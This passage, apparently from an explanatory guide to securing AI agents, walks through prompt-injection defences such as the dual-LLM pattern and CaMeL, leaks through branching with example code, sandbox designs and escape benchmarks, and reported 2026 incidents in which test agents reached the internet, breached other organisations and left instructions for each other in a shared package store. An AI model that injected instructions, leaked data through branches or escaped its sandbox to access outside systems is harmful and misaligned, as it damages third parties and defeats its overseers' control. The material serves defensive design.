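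Bad data can change an action in two ways. It can change the control flow, meaning which tools the agent calls and in what order, as when white text in an email makes the planning agent edit the supplier file. It can also change the data flow, meaning the values that go into those calls, as when the account number ending in 7740 appears in an otherwise proper payment. Builders can protect control flow by keeping outside text away from the model that chooses the calls. Protecting data flow requires more mechanisms and blocks more legitimate work.

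### The dual-LLM pattern

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes dividing the agent into two language models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and chooses the tool calls, but never reads untrusted content. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools, and the design assumes an attacker may control its output at any time. The controller runs the tools and passes data between the models under variable names.

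If a clerk asks such an agent to pay the invoice in Marlow Print's latest email, the run goes as follows:

1. The privileged model asks for the email and names the result $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores its text as $VAR1. It tells the privileged model only that the step is complete.
3. The privileged model orders an extraction of the account number and the amount from $VAR1.
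4. The controller puts the email's text into a prompt for the quarantined model and stores the two answers as $VAR2 and $VAR3.
5. The privileged model orders a payment of $VAR3 to $VAR2. The controller fills in the values and calls the bank.

White text in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot edit the supplier file or start another payment. At worst, the text makes the model return false values for $VAR2 and $VAR3.

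Willison allows one exception to the rule that the privileged model never sees the quarantined model's output. If the output must be one of a fixed set of categories, such as "invoice", "reminder" or "other", the controller can pass it on after checking that it matches one of them. Free text must never go through, because it could carry the injection. He called his solution "pretty bad", partly because one mistake in the controller that lets untrusted text through would undo the whole protection. An attacker could also use the agent's answer to trick the user into copying private data to an outside website.

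### CaMeL and the plan as a program

Two years later, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind described a further gap. In their example, which Willison (2025) discusses in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting. The privileged model never reads the meeting notes, but the quarantined model takes Bob's address from them, so anyone who can edit the notes can substitute their own. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the attacker.

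CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), their system, keeps the two models and adds checks on the values that pass between steps. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, before the agent opens any email. For Marlow's invoice the plan might be:

```
email = get_latest_email(sender="Marlow Print")
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
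    "Find the amount and account number in [email]",
    output_schema=Invoice
)
send_money(recipient=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

`output_schema` forces the quarantined model's answer into fixed fields, like the typed messages between agents. A custom interpreter runs the plan piece by piece, so it knows which values each new value came from. It attaches a source tag and a reader tag to every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes these tags in detail. The source tag records where the value came from, and the reader tag lists who may see it. For a calendar entry, the readers might be the user and the invited guests. The entry's description counts as trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted otherwise.

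When the plan combines values, the result takes the stricter tag. In the simplest form, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) sets out, there are two labels for integrity, trusted (T) and untrusted (U), and two for confidentiality, public (L) and secret (H). Their order is

T ⊑ U and L ⊑ H,

where ⊑ means that data with the label on the left may flow to places that accept the label on the right. A value computed from x and y gets the label ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), the lowest label that is at least as high as both. One untrusted input is enough to make the result untrusted.

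Each tool has a policy, a short Python function that the interpreter runs at every call. The function receives the arguments with their tags and returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. For `send_money`, a sensible policy would require the recipient's account number to come from a trusted source. The policy checks where a value came from and does not judge whether it is right.

### Marlow's invoice under CaMeL

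The fraudster's version of the email contains instructions in white text to update the supplier file and make an extra payment of €5,000. The plan includes neither step, and the email can't add steps to it. The instructions might influence the quarantined model's output, but that output can only be an amount and an account number.

The fraudster can still put 7740 in the account field. The number is correctly formatted, so without a policy the interpreter would send the money there. With the policy on `send_money`, the interpreter traces the recipient's number to an email and blocks the payment. It would also block the payment if the number came from an accidental misreading of a quoted thread, which is an advantage over defences that look for malicious text.

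The policy would also block Marlow's correct number, 2291, if it came from the email, because a source tag records where a value came from, not whether it is correct. To pay anyone under this policy, the plan has to look up the account in the supplier file with a call such as `get_supplier_account("Marlow Print")`. If only staff can edit that file, the payment goes through and neither version of the email can redirect it.

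The amount remains a problem because it comes from the invoice. A policy that ignores where amounts come from would let an invoice for €184,000 through, while a policy that requires trusted amounts would stop every invoice. The company would need an independent record to check the amount against, such as a purchase order, or a person to approve it.

If the system marks everything in the supplier file as trusted, a number such as 7740 loses its untrusted tag when an agent copies it there from an email, and later payments that use it pass the check. The system must either refuse to write untrusted values to the file or store their tags with them.

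### FIDES and simpler designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), by Manuel Costa and colleagues, presents FIDES, which also labels data by integrity and confidentiality. CaMeL's planner writes a program in advance, whereas FIDES keeps the usual agent loop, in which the planner chooses each call after seeing earlier results. If the planner read untrusted text, its whole context would become untrusted and the policy would block important calls from then on. FIDES therefore hides selected results behind variable names, as in the dual-LLM pattern. Costa and colleagues found that it completed a wide range of AgentDojo tasks with a modest loss compared with unprotected systems.

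The two systems also differ in what their designers proved. According to Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, FIDES has a security theorem for one agent loop, while CaMeL allows many more kinds of plan but has no comparable theorem. FIDES also deliberately relaxes its protection of secrets. It does not track secrets through a program's branches, and it has an optional exemption for values with few possibilities, such as yes or no, though its designers left that exemption off in their evaluation. Garby and colleagues object that a reviewer looking at one run can't tell an intended exemption from a leak.

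In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), Luca Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, so they recommend limiting what each agent can do. Their patterns share the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. One such pattern is the dual-LLM pattern. Another is to plan before executing, which fixes the tool calls before the agent reads any outside data but does not by itself protect the values in those calls.

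A still simpler design withdraws tools from the agent when it first reads untrusted text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) calls this a fence and proves that it prevents injections from adding leaks to any fixed plan. The proof assumes that the fence covers every tool an injection could call, that it never gives a tool back, and that each injection is a single call on a schedule fixed in advance. If the agent loses its sending tool only after reading an email, an injected call can run before the tool is withdrawn. A fence is too restrictive for paying invoices, because the agent would lose the payment tool as soon as it opened the invoice.

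### Leaks through branching

Tags that follow copied values can miss information that leaks through which step a plan runs. Dongol demonstrated this with a plan that queries the quarantined model and then sends either 1 or 0, depending on the answer. Both messages are public constants, so they pass the tag check. But the quarantined model has also read the user's private notes, and an injection can make its answer depend on them. The recipient then learns something about the notes by seeing whether 1 or 0 arrives.

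The same could happen in the invoice system. Suppose a supplier emails to ask for early payment, and the quarantined model reads the request together with the company's cash forecast. The plan replies "yes" or "no" based on the model's answer. If a hidden line in the email tells the model to answer "yes" when the company holds more than a million euros, the reply reveals to the supplier whether it does.

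CaMeL's normal mode, as Dongol models it, has this leak. Its strict mode also tags values with the conditions that control them, so a message sent inside a branch that depends on secret data counts as secret. Garby and colleagues found that tagging the branch a program takes is still not enough, because information can escape through the branch it does not take. Their example follows a pattern known since the 1970s, and a version of it might look like this:

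```
rich = True
tmp = True
if balance > 1000000:
    tmp = False
if tmp:
    rich = False
if rich:
    send_email("outsider@example.com", "rich")
```

| | Balance above a million | Balance of a million or less |
|---|---|---|
| `tmp` after the test on the balance | False, tagged secret | True, public |
| `rich` after the test on `tmp` | True, public | False, public |
| Email to the outsider | Sent | Not sent |

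When the balance is high, the program skips the line `rich = False`, so the interpreter never attaches a secret tag to `rich`. The value still reveals whether the balance is above a million, and the final check allows the email because it finds only public data.

Garby and colleagues found another leak, in the loop that asks CaMeL's planner to try again when a plan fails. The loop runs outside the interpreter and has no tags. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so one attempt can reveal one bit and repeated attempts can reveal more. About 20 bits can identify a whole number up to a million. CaMeL censors error messages to reduce this leak, but without a formal guarantee. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a proposal from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) add that a plan can reveal a secret through how many times it repeats a call, through errors or through its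 running time.

Some of these leaks are more likely to matter than others. The program with `rich` and `tmp` is odd enough that an honest planner would rarely write it, and the planner does not see the attacker's email. A plan that branches on an answer from the quarantined model is much more ordinary.

Branching can also be a risk when no secret is involved. If a plan pays an invoice only when the quarantined model classifies it as genuine, the email influences whether a payment happens, even though the recipient comes from the supplier file. An injection can therefore influence which of the plan's existing lines run, although it can't add new ones.

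### Proving that an agent does not leak

To close such gaps, Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label, as does the conversation with the model. Each response inherits the conversation's label, so a plan written after the model has read an untrusted email is also untrusted. A program can copy a conversation, have the model read the email in the copy, and then discard the copy. This reproduces the dual-LLM separation in a few lines of code, without building it permanently into the system. If a secret condition would change a public conversation, the interpreter stops the run, which prevents the leak through an untaken branch.

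The property they proved is a form of noninterference, meaning that data an observer may not see has no influence on what the observer does see. Because a language model's output is random, the theorem compares probabilities. Let μ and ν be the distributions of what the observer sees in two situations that differ only in hidden data. Some of their probability may be missing, because some runs never finish. The theorem says that there is a third distribution ω, with total probability at most 1, such that μ(q) ≤ ω(q) and ν(q) ≤ ω(q) for every outcome q. It follows that

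½ · Σ |μ(q) − ν(q)| ≤ (d₁ + d₂) / 2,

where the sum runs over all outcomes and d₁ and d₂ are the probabilities that a run does not finish in each situation. If every run finishes, the right-hand side is 0 and the observer sees exactly the same distribution either way. If 10% of runs stop early in both situations, the distributions can differ by at most 0.1. The theorem therefore leaves room for small leaks through stopping.

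Garby and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. The theorems cover the interpreter that actually calls the language model, but not cases where a developer labels an outside source as trusted or forgets to put a check on the payment tool.

Strict noninterference also rules out useful behaviour that reveals private data by design, such as an assistant sending its user's availability to people who request a meeting. Dongol therefore compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can use it to distinguish only those secrets that some input to the reference agent would also distinguish. This definition permits an injection that makes the assistant send the calendar, because an ordinary meeting request would have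 done the same, but not one that makes it send a password reset code.

Dongol applied the definition to small models of existing defences. The dual-LLM pattern without tags leaks, because the quarantined model can quote private notes in an answer that the plan then sends. With tags it is secure whatever the quarantined model does, but the monitor also blocks the legitimate reply. An agent that can do nothing would also meet the definition, so the share of completed tasks matters here too. The definition covers only information leaks, so it does not address a payment to the wrong account, which may reveal nothing.

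### Checking a plan before it runs

Model checking is impractical for a language model's free-running behaviour, but a CaMeL plan is a short program with a limited number of steps. Nikolaou and colleagues use this in CaMeLoT, which examines the plan before the agent calls any tool. It turns the program into a finite-state machine, a map of the points the program can reach and the moves between them, and marks which values are tainted, meaning that they may come from an untrusted source. A model checker then searches every path for a violation of rules such as

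AG(call_send_money ⇒ ¬(recipient_tainted ∨ amount_tainted)).

AG means "at every point on every path", so the rule forbids any payment whose recipient or amount is tainted. For the plan that takes Marlow's account number from the email, the checker would return the path that leads to the payment, and the planner could use it to make a new plan. The checker allows for any number of repetitions of a loop, so it may reject some safe plans, but it does not miss a violation because a loop runs more often than expected.

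CaMeLoT reproduced 22 of the 28 security policies that Nikolaou and colleagues took from CaMeL. The other six depend at least partly on facts that become known only during the run, such as who currently has access to a shared file, so CaMeL's checks must still run afterward. CaMeLoT can also check rules about a whole plan, for example that any incident ticket the agent opens must later be resolved or passed to a specialist. In a test with seven deliberately unsafe plans for a security team, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose most of these plans to break rules that CaMeL can't express, so the test shows that CaMeLoT can check a wider range of rules, but not that it has a higher detection rate in general.

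### What strict tags cost

In a passage Willison quotes, Debenedetti and colleagues write that CaMeL "effectively solves" AgentDojo. Later tests by other researchers suggest that this security has a major drawback. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with its policy checks on and off, and compared it with Randori, their own agent in LLMbda. The figures come from three attempts at each task, without attacks.

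| System | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.7-plus | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | Not tested | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | Not tested | 37.5% |
| Randori, with endorsement | 75.0% | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Randori, without endorsement | Not tested | 62.5% | 54.2% |

CaMeL completed roughly half as many tasks with the policies on as with them off. It separated the two models in both cases, so the difference shows only the effect of the policy checks, not the effect of using CaMeL instead of an unprotected agent. The estimates are also imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, and the 95% confidence interval around 37.5% extends more than 26 points in each direction.

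Other tests support the same conclusion, however. Garby and colleagues cite results for TypeGuard, a system with similar rules, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. In Nikolaou and colleagues' tests with Claude Haiku 4.5, CaMeL completed 49 of the 97 AgentDojo tasks. Another 22 failed because the plan did not do what the user wanted, and most of the remaining failures were policy refusals. These tests included no attacks, so the refusals prevented no harm. Most followed the rules correctly, since the rules forbid using untrusted data in those calls.

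The policies seem to add little security on this benchmark. Attacks succeeded in 5 of the 622 completed banking runs under attack without the policies, and in none of the 588 with them. Separating the two models had already stopped nearly all the attacks. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needed a step that would not normally appear in the plan. Two of the five successes came from a task that told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. The privileged model wrote a plan that could turn each line of the file into a tool call, so the file's contents could determine what the agent did. The separation offers little protection when the right plan depends on what the agent reads.

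The 5 in 622 result offers limited reassurance to a company that pays invoices. Most of the benchmark's attacks try to add an action, whereas a fraudster who sends a plausible invoice only needs to change a value. The source tags are meant to stop that kind of attack.

Randori recovers most of the lost tasks through endorsement, an explicit instruction in the plan to treat an untrusted value as trusted. The privileged model has to write this instruction before the agent reads any outside data. Endorsement carries little risk when the quarantined model must choose one of eight categories, because an attacker who controls the choice can pass on at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits. Endorsing an account number is much riskier, because any number the attacker supplies then counts as trusted. Garby and colleagues proved that endorsing a value cannot make secret data public.

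Across the three models, attacks succeeded in 2 of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Both involved the same task, in which the user asks the agent to follow the payment instructions in a file, and the attacker has replaced the file with a false payment request. This is essentially the Marlow fraud. Without endorsement, Randori blocks the attack but cannot pay a genuine bill of this kind either. Garby and colleagues note that researchers on four systems encountered such attacks, in which the malicious content looks like ordinary data, and they regard them as a limit of the whole approach.

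Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that users who must approve every refused call may start approving everything. The second model also adds delay and expense, although Willison points out that it can be small enough to run on the user's own computer, which keeps private data away from the company that hosts the planner.

Builders can avoid some refusals by having the plan read the values it needs from a trusted source. Marlow's account number is already in the supplier file, so the payment doesn't require endorsing the number in the email. A new supplier has no entry, so somebody at the company will have to phone the supplier for its bank details.

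## Containing what an agent's code, network access and credentials can reach

CaMeL's policies apply only to actions that pass through its interpreter. Many agents also write and run code, and a script on the company's server could edit the supplier file directly, regardless of the account number's tags. To prevent this, the builder has to limit what the machine lets the agent's code reach.

### Four kinds of sandbox

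To open a file or a network connection, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host machine, which matters because a flaw in a shared part can let a program escape the sandbox.

With process restrictions, the agent's code runs in the user's ordinary environment, but the kernel refuses some of its requests. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes this approach in its coding agent, Codex, whose default setting blocks network access and lets commands write only inside the project folder. Commands can still read most of the disk, because compilers and similar tools need files from all over it, and some of those files may contain passwords.

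A container gives the code its own file system and list of running programs but uses the host's kernel. A kernel flaw or a careless configuration can expose the host and every other container on it. SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tests models on 18 such scenarios. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reported in March that leading models escaped containers with well-known configuration mistakes but solved none of the kernel-level cases.

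A user-space kernel is an ordinary program that runs between an agent's code and the host's kernel. It handles most system calls itself and passes on only a restricted set, so an attacker usually needs to exploit one flaw in the user-space kernel and another in the host to break out. Anthropic uses one called gVisor for code that its Claude models run in its chat service, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

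A small virtual machine, or microVM, has its own complete kernel. It shares only the hardware and the hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware between virtual machines. Code that takes over that kernel still has to break through the hypervisor to reach the host.

Ethan Young and colleagues measured gVisor's performance overhead relative to ordinary containers in 2019. Alexandru Agache and colleagues at Amazon published figures for their microVM software, Firecracker, in 2020. Both sets of figures are old, and gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files.

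| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What a fault in the shared part exposes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Kernel, installed programs, most readable files | The user's files, or the whole machine if the fault is in the kernel | Almost no delay |
| Container | Kernel | The host and its other containers | Short start-up |
| User-space kernel | A restricted set of host system calls | The host, usually only after a second fault in the substitute kernel | Memory allocation 2.5 times slower, opening some files 216 times slower (2019) |
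| MicroVM | Hypervisor and hardware | The host and its other virtual machines | Under 125 milliseconds to start, under 5 MB of extra memory (2020) |

A delay of an eighth of a second matters little to an agent that waits several seconds for each model response. Convenience is a more common reason than speed for choosing weaker isolation. OpenAI kept Codex in the user's own environment because recreating a developer's laptop setup inside a container takes work and some tools have to run on the host.

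Anthropic had other problems with Claude Cowork, its agent for general office work. The first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so any failure at start-up made the product unusable. Anthropic then moved the agent's loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security software also could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Administrators can now retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not live monitoring. A builder who wants both isolation and runtime monitoring therefore has to plan how to send the trace from the sandbox to the monitor.

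A sandbox can also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved about 93% of its permission requests and paid less attention as they received more. After Anthropic added process restrictions, the number of requests fell by 84%.

### Network allow-lists

An agent that reads confidential files does much less damage if it can't send them anywhere. The usual control is an allow-list of approved addresses. The sandbox blocks all outgoing connections except those to a proxy, which forwards traffic only to addresses on the list.

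In a February 2026 test without an allow-list for outbound connections, an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine work but included a step to send the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A system that tags data by its source would have treated the prompt as trusted because the user supplied it. An allow-list would have blocked the transfer regardless of who requested it.

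An allow-list can still let an attacker steal data through an approved address, as Anthropic learned from an outside report on Claude Cowork. A malicious file in the user's folder caused the agent to upload other files to the attacker's account on Anthropic's own service. Cowork can't work without that service, so its address was on the allow-list, and the proxy let the upload through. Anthropic concluded that approving an address allows every function anyone can reach there. Its new proxy also checks that each request carries the session's own token.

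A rule that lets the payments agent reach the bank's address is too broad. The proxy should permit only the function that creates payments from the company's account, and refuse those that add users or raise limits. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends that a person approve each connection outside the list, because one approval that covers all later connections soon becomes a permanent gap in the restrictions.

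### Credentials and data

Most services recognise a program by an API token, a long string that works like a password. Developers usually put the token in a settings file or variable that the agent's code can read, so an attacker can steal it by injecting an instruction. A proxy can hold the token instead. Willison (2026) describes a version from the software company Deno in which the code inside the sandbox has access only to a placeholder. When a request goes to the approved address, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token.

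Keeping a token in a proxy prevents its theft through the agent, but not its misuse. A payments agent that has no access to the bank's token can still send money to the wrong account through the proxy.

Restricting the token itself limits how it can be misused. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026), which promotes the company's own product, describes agents that prove their identity to receive a very short-lived token, though many services don't support this. A bank token could be valid for ten minutes and for one payment of €18,400 to the account on file. A thief could then only trigger a payment that the company had already ordered. Software outside the agent's control has to issue such tokens based on the order and the supplier file, because an agent that could choose the terms could remove the limits.

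An agent's access to data can also be limited. Claude Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without deletion. Alternatively, the agent can work on a copy, and a separate program can review its changes before applying them to the original. Copies go out of date, though, so a planning agent working from a copy of the ledger made in the morning won't see a payment made at noon and may order it again.

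### What the invoice agents can reach

Suppose the company runs all four agents under one user account on one server, with the bank's token in a settings file. The agents' prompts describe four separate jobs, but any code they run has the same access. The table compares this arrangement with one that runs each agent's code in its own microVM. The agents' loops run outside the microVMs and communicate with the language model, so the microVMs don't need a connection to it.

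| Agent | Can reach before | Can reach after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | The mailbox, plus the supplier file, ledger, bank token and open internet | A read-only copy of one email and its attachments; no network and no credentials |
| Planning agent | The supplier file and ledger, both writable, plus the mailbox, bank token and open internet | The extracted record, read-only copies of the supplier file and ledger, and a queue for payment orders |
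| Payments agent | The bank with full access, plus the mailbox, ledger, writable supplier file and open internet | One order, a read-only supplier file, and the bank's payment function through a proxy that holds the token |
| Reporting agent | The bank's confirmations and the ledger, plus the mailbox, supplier file, bank token and open internet | The bank's confirmations through a read-only token, and a ledger to which it can add entries but not change old ones |

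If an attachment now gets the reading agent to run malicious code, that code can reach only one email and can't send it anywhere. Destroying the microVM after each email also removes anything the code left behind, so it can't affect the next email. People who work with Kata, an open-source microVM project, promote this benefit in Superuser, a magazine published by the foundation that hosts Kata.

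Sandboxing the reading agent doesn't stop a misread account number or an inflated amount, because the agent is supposed to send the record out of the sandbox. Checking the record against the read-only supplier file still catches a wrong account number, but none of these measures catches an inflated amount.

### Trusted programs outside the sandbox

Almost every agent produces something that another program uses, and that program may have far more access than the agent. In OpenAI's example, Codex may change any ordinary file in the project folder, including the copy of a code-formatting tool that developers often keep there. If the user's editor runs that tool on every save, the agent's changes run outside the sandbox with all the user's permissions, and they can cause harm even though the sandbox enforced all its rules.

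The same problem can arise before the agent has done anything. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code running code before the user had agreed to trust a project. In the most direct case, the program read the project's settings at start-up and ran a command that an attacker had put there. Claude Code now reads the settings only after the user has agreed.

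Such cases seem to be common in coding tools. Ziv Karliner, head of the security company Pillar Security, wrote in SC Media that the company's researchers had presented seven at the 2026 Black Hat conference, all involving trusted software outside the sandbox.

To close this gap, Codex makes certain folders read-only, even inside the project, because other programs take commands or settings from them. NVIDIA considers it mandatory to block changes to configuration files, wherever they are, and recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything it starts. If the files can't be protected and the editor can't be sandboxed, the outside program has to treat the agent's output as untrusted.

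In the invoice system, the payments agent might write its orders to a file that an outside program uploads each night using the company's full bank credentials. The agent has no network access and no token, yet the bank pays whatever the file lists. The boundary therefore has to include the upload program, and any check on payments belongs in that program.

### The 2026 incidents

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that agents in their own tests had broken into other organisations' systems. The tests measured hacking skill, and the companies had deliberately left out safeguards they use in their products.

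OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for open-source models and datasets. They had no direct internet access, but they exploited unknown flaws in supporting software and got out through a service that the sandbox left open. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* contains a timeline:

- On 20 April agents first wrote a file to that service, a shared store of software packages.
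- On 12 May an agent left the first message there, and on 26 May agents first reached outside hosts.
- On 5 July, after the store had failed under sustained agent activity, responders noticed something unusual and opened a security incident. A rebuilt store was running the next day.
- By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work with the models involved, though it found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

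The Hugging Face breach lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, so it came after the rebuild. The shutdown came 58 days after the first contact with outside hosts. The agents also used an account at another company and an application that a third company's customer had left open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

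According to the report, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), and some of these may be impossible. Yet these tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their messages. Agents that could not finish a task by the intended route kept looking for another, and they were more likely to join in when OpenAI allowed them more reasoning. A company should therefore expect agents to test its security boundaries more when a task is blocked than when everything works.

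OpenAI announced that high-risk code would run only in sandboxes based on virtual machines, behind two independent layers of network control, with no direct or indirect route to the internet beyond a service that supplies stored copies. It is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI says its present monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it made that judgement after it knew what to look for.

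In response, Anthropic reviewed its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. Six of these runs, in three incidents, gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The earliest dated from April. In the most serious incident, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. One of these systems was a security company's scanner, which automatically installed packages to inspect them, so here too a trusted program acted on an agent's output.

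Claude didn't have to break out of a sandbox in these cases, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left machines connected to the internet that should have been offline. According to Claude's prompt, they were offline. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure how often an agent with an open connection will misuse it, because the total includes every run that could have obtained access.

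The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began, and promised more continuous monitoring and stricter checks on outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a different kind of case, which AISI reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it access, so the network boundary did not block them.

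Both companies paused some training, Anthropic for several weeks and OpenAI for two, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic later tested two newer models in a simulation of one of the incidents. They took harmful actions much less often than Mythos 5, but still at rates the company called concerning. They took these actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the test provides little evidence of how they would behave on a real network.

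### Whether sandboxing is enough

At the end of September, Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to judge the argument that followed. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026) gives support to both sides.

Some observers attribute the incidents to bad sandboxes. Thomas Ptacek, a security specialist whom Willison quotes, thinks that an openly available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way, and that the escape surprises only people who "assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes". Green's history fits this view. He writes that an OpenAI team saw an agent posting messages in late May and did nothing, and that the July rebuild left unpatched a flaw that had been public for weeks. Anthropic's incidents involved an open connection. Its engineers also report that standard components such as gVisor and hypervisors held up in their products,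 while a proxy they had written failed.

Buyers who rely on sandboxes need a way to tell good ones from bad ones. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the head of a software company, points to the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, which was published in March 2026 and rates each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A layer scores 1 if it relies on a rule that a program can ignore, and 4 if the resource it protects, such as a token held by a proxy, does not exist inside the sandbox. Most of the published ratings are based on the products' documentation rather than tests.

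Others doubt that ordinary isolation can hold agents that are good at finding flaws. In September, Schneier (2026) endorsed a tester's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills, in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*. Six months earlier, the models in SandboxEscapeBench had failed at the kernel-level cases. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the fact that a sandbox held in spring does not prove that it would hold in autumn. In late September, weeks after describing its tighter network controls, OpenAI announced another pause because an agent in training had reached an outside chatbot.

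Containment gets harder as the number of runs grows. If each run had a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking out, the chance of at least one escape in 141,006 runs would be about 76%. A second barrier that stopped 99% of those escapes would lower that chance to about 1.4%. As with agents that vote, this works only if the barriers fail independently, which is why OpenAI now wants separate controls at the sandbox and in the surrounding network.

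Outsiders can't tell how much poorly built sandboxes are to blame. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), Harvard computer scientist James Mickens calls the companies' accounts plausible but says the public can't fully verify them without more detail. His group is working on software and hardware that would make escapes harder, so he evidently thinks sandboxes could be much better.

In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that the OpenAI agents ran in separate sandboxes and still influenced one another, because they could leave instructions in a shared package store. Stronger sandboxes don't solve this problem. Personal agents could influence one another in the same way through email and shared documents, which he thinks creates the conditions for a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. He adds that OpenAI researchers have shown models passing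 on self-replicating injections in tests, though nobody has seen one in real use.

This seems to me the stronger objection, because it doesn't depend on any flaw in the sandbox.

Agents are useful only if something they write reaches other people or programs. The payments agent, for example, has to be able to pay. Its microVM and proxy can't distinguish a correct order from a mistaken one, so the company needs a rule about payments to do that.

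## Writing rules that a monitor can check

A company's payment policy might include the sentence "Pay only suppliers we know, and get a manager's approval for anything unusual." A monitor cannot check this rule until somebody decides which tool calls count as paying, what evidence makes a supplier known, and when a payment is unusual. Each decision replaces a phrase with a test that code can run on the trace. Some of the meaning may be lost; for example, "unusual" may become a limit in euros.

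### Four classes of rule

Rules differ in how much information a monitor has to store to check them. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four classes of rules, which the table applies to invoices.

| The rule depends on | Invoice example | What the monitor needs |
|---|---|---|
| The current call | No single payment exceeds €20,000 | The amount in the proposed call |
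| Earlier data | No payment goes to an account that has not appeared in the company's account data | Account numbers from earlier results |
| Elapsed time | No payment goes out without a manager's approval in the previous 24 hours | Earlier approvals and reliable times |
| The meaning of text | No email to a supplier reveals the company's financial position | A judge that interprets the email |

The €20,000 limit would stop an inflated invoice for €184,000, which a sandbox would let through. But the limit would allow all three misdirected Marlow payments, because the largest was €18,400 and nothing in the call shows that 7740 is the wrong account. To catch those payments, the monitor has to compare each call with an earlier event.

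### Reading a temporal formula

Temporal logic adds operators for the order of events to ordinary logic. Rules for agents mostly use these:

- □, "always": the condition holds at every point in the run.
- ◆, "once": the condition held at some point up to now.
- ◇, "eventually": the condition will hold at some later point.
- U, "until": one condition holds until another becomes true.
- A window such as [0, 24], which limits an operator to a period, here the last 24 hours.

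With the first two, the payee rule becomes

□ ∀p. (transfer(p) → ◆ known_payee(p)).

This reads "always, for every payee p, if the agent transfers money to p, then p was at some point a known payee". In everyday English, the agent may transfer money only to a payee that appeared earlier in account data. The part "for every payee p" (∀p) makes both halves of the rule refer to the same payee. Without it, one known supplier anywhere in the run would be enough to permit payments to anyone.

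Suppose the agent looks up past transactions and the result contains Marlow's account ending in 2291. The monitor records known_payee(2291). A transfer to 2291 then satisfies the rule, and a transfer to 7740 breaks it. In practice the monitor searches for the violation, so the same rule in a monitor's input might be

`transfer(p) AND NOT (ONCE known_payee(p))`

A rule about time needs only a window. If approval(i) marks a manager's approval of invoice i, the violation is

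`payment(i) AND NOT (ONCE[0,24] approval(i))`

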